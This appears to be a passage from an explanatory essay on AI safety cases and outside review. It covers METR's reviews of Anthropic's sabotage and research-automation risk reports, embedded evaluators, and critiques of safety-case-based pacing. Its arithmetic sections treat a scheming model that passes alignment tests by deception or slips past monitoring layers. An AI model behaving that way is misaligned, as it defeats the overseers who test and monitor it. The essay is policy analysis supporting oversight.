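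The checklist commits the company to a specific answer, which anyone who later finds it was wrong can point to. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, and also asked to interview employees who had not yet seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system. METR's follow-up questions led to the correction about chain-of-thought training.

For the most part, though, METR had to take Anthropic's word. It could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer models, and it managed to interview only one employee. An invented example shows how little one interview can reveal. Suppose that an answer is wrong, that 10% of the relevant staff know this, and that those who know would mention it 80% of the time. One interview then has an 8% chance of exposing the error. Twenty interviews have a chance of

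1 − 0.92^20 ≈ 81%.

If people are afraid to speak, and those who know mention the error only 20% of the time, the chance for twenty interviews falls to

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%.

Staff may be afraid to speak openly. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to OpenAI's oversight bodies after the company dismissed all three. Wang had co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme, and Balesni is the lead author of the scheming sketch. They warn that communications about their dismissal have made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that safety staff need to be able to work closely with outside experts. This is one side of a dispute, but an outside reviewer who relies on interviews would want to know whether this fear exists.

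In late 2026, both companies went beyond questionnaires. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR employees had received access similar to that of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports, although it could have vetoed METR's review in March. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

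An embedded assessor may be able to read training records instead of asking what is in them, which is a large improvement on a checklist. An assessor such as METR can publish a finding that an assumption is false, but it can't make the company act on it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared METR's role to that of bank examiners. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank examiners matter only because the government can impose serious penalties.

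The objection would be weaker if the arrangement became law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists embedded evaluators with employee-like access among the principles that Amodei proposes for AI legislation. Even without penalties, outside confirmation helps readers who want to know whether a safety case is sound, though it helps less if they need to be sure that the company will respond when it is not.

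### How well repair has worked

METR's reviews are the best evidence so far on whether outside criticism improves these arguments. It has published three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports:

| Review | Subject | Does METR agree with the conclusion? | METR's view of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Yes | Strong enough to support the conclusion, with some gaps |
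| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | Several supporting claims are weak |
| May 2026 | Automation of research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Yes, because of later evidence | Inadequate |

The 2025 review is the clearest success. An earlier version listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists three significant and nine minor. Some of the remaining issues were new, so Anthropic must have resolved more of the original ones than the difference between the totals. One remaining significant issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of the actions needed to sabotage safety research or poison training data. METR thought current models might conceivably manage either if the company took no precautions.

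The May 2026 review is much more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR objected that a staff survey behind this conclusion was too small and its questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could automate all of it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

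METR agreed with the conclusion because of what it had learned since the release of Opus 4.6. Its own tests had indicated that the model could not automate research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. The March review had also relied partly on the weeks of public use without a major incident.

Such evidence comes too late to justify a release. If Anna eats a slice of the cake and feels fine, she has a good reason to eat a second slice, but she took the risk of eating the first without that evidence. A developer who counts on public use to complete the argument has to expose the public to the risk to find out how large it is. The record also helps only a little with the next model, which may be more capable.

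Of the two kinds of later evidence, public use and METR's tests, only the tests could have come before the release, if METR had had the model and enough time. Anthropic sent METR the first draft of its Opus 4.6 report on 11 February 2026, and METR finished its review about three weeks later, when the model was already in public use. Assessors who work inside the company could start much earlier. OpenAI's guidelines would move the argument earlier still, because they call for safety documentation before a training run continues.

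### Can anyone make a compelling case for a dangerous model?

METR's three reviews all concern models it considered unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) doubts that the method would work for a more dangerous model. He criticises a proposal to make companies halt development until outside auditors find their safety cases convincing. He thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under heavy pressure to let the company continue. He expects companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

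Some arithmetic supports his doubt. Suppose that a company starts with a 20% chance that its new model is scheming, and that a scheming model would cause a catastrophe unless something stopped it. To get down to the one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues allow in their illustration, the company needs evidence and safeguards that together reduce the odds by a factor of about

0.25 ÷ 0.0000001 = 2,500,000.

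If a scheming model has a 5% chance of passing the alignment tests by deception, passing them reduces the odds by a factor of 20 at most. A monitoring system that misses 5% of attempts provides another factor of 20. The company would need five such layers, since 20^5 = 3,200,000, and all five would have to be independent, because a single trick that got past several of them would invalidate the calculation. A limit of one in 1,000 would require a factor of only 250, or two such layers, but few people would accept that chance of a catastrophe.

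Safety assurance researchers can reply that nobody has yet tried the full method. If Feakins and colleagues are right that the AI sketches left out much of it, the weakness of the sketches shows what happens when people only test a finished model, and the full method might do better. The full method would also supply some of the independent layers that the calculation requires, because decisions about training data or hardware fail for different reasons than test scores do.

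In the RobotCorp trial, the team could not make the safety case it had planned, so it changed the system until a case looked possible. It added limits on the robots' movements that no software can override, and denied the agent access to the tools that check its code. A robot arm that physically can't move fast enough to injure anyone is safe around people even if the software is malicious. Auditors could therefore judge a safety case built on such limits even if they could never be sure of the model's goals.

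This works best when harm has to pass through something narrow, such as a motor. An equivalent is much harder to find for models that do AI research or have internet access, the models that worry Westover most. The RobotCorp team partly agrees with him. It knows of no safety case that uses a model's alignment to show that it is harmless everywhere, and it accepts that current concepts may not be enough for a superhuman AI.

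Westover also objects that blocking dangerous deployments would come too late, because someone could steal a model or the methods behind it before deployment. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this by covering training as well as deployment, but a safety case for a training run would not necessarily cover the theft of research ideas. Westover still wants researchers to develop a proper science of risk assessment, but he wants governments to slow AI development now while they do so, for example by barring companies from using models less than six months old for AI research.

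Assurance researchers could accept most of that programme, since their methods would be part of such a science. The main disagreement is over what happens in the meantime when a company can't complete its safety case. Under the method's rules, the system then counts as unsafe, and the company has to change it or stop. Westover expects companies to give in to commercial pressure instead. OpenAI accepted such a result when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but the decision was its own, and under its guidelines only its senior leaders can veto a training run.
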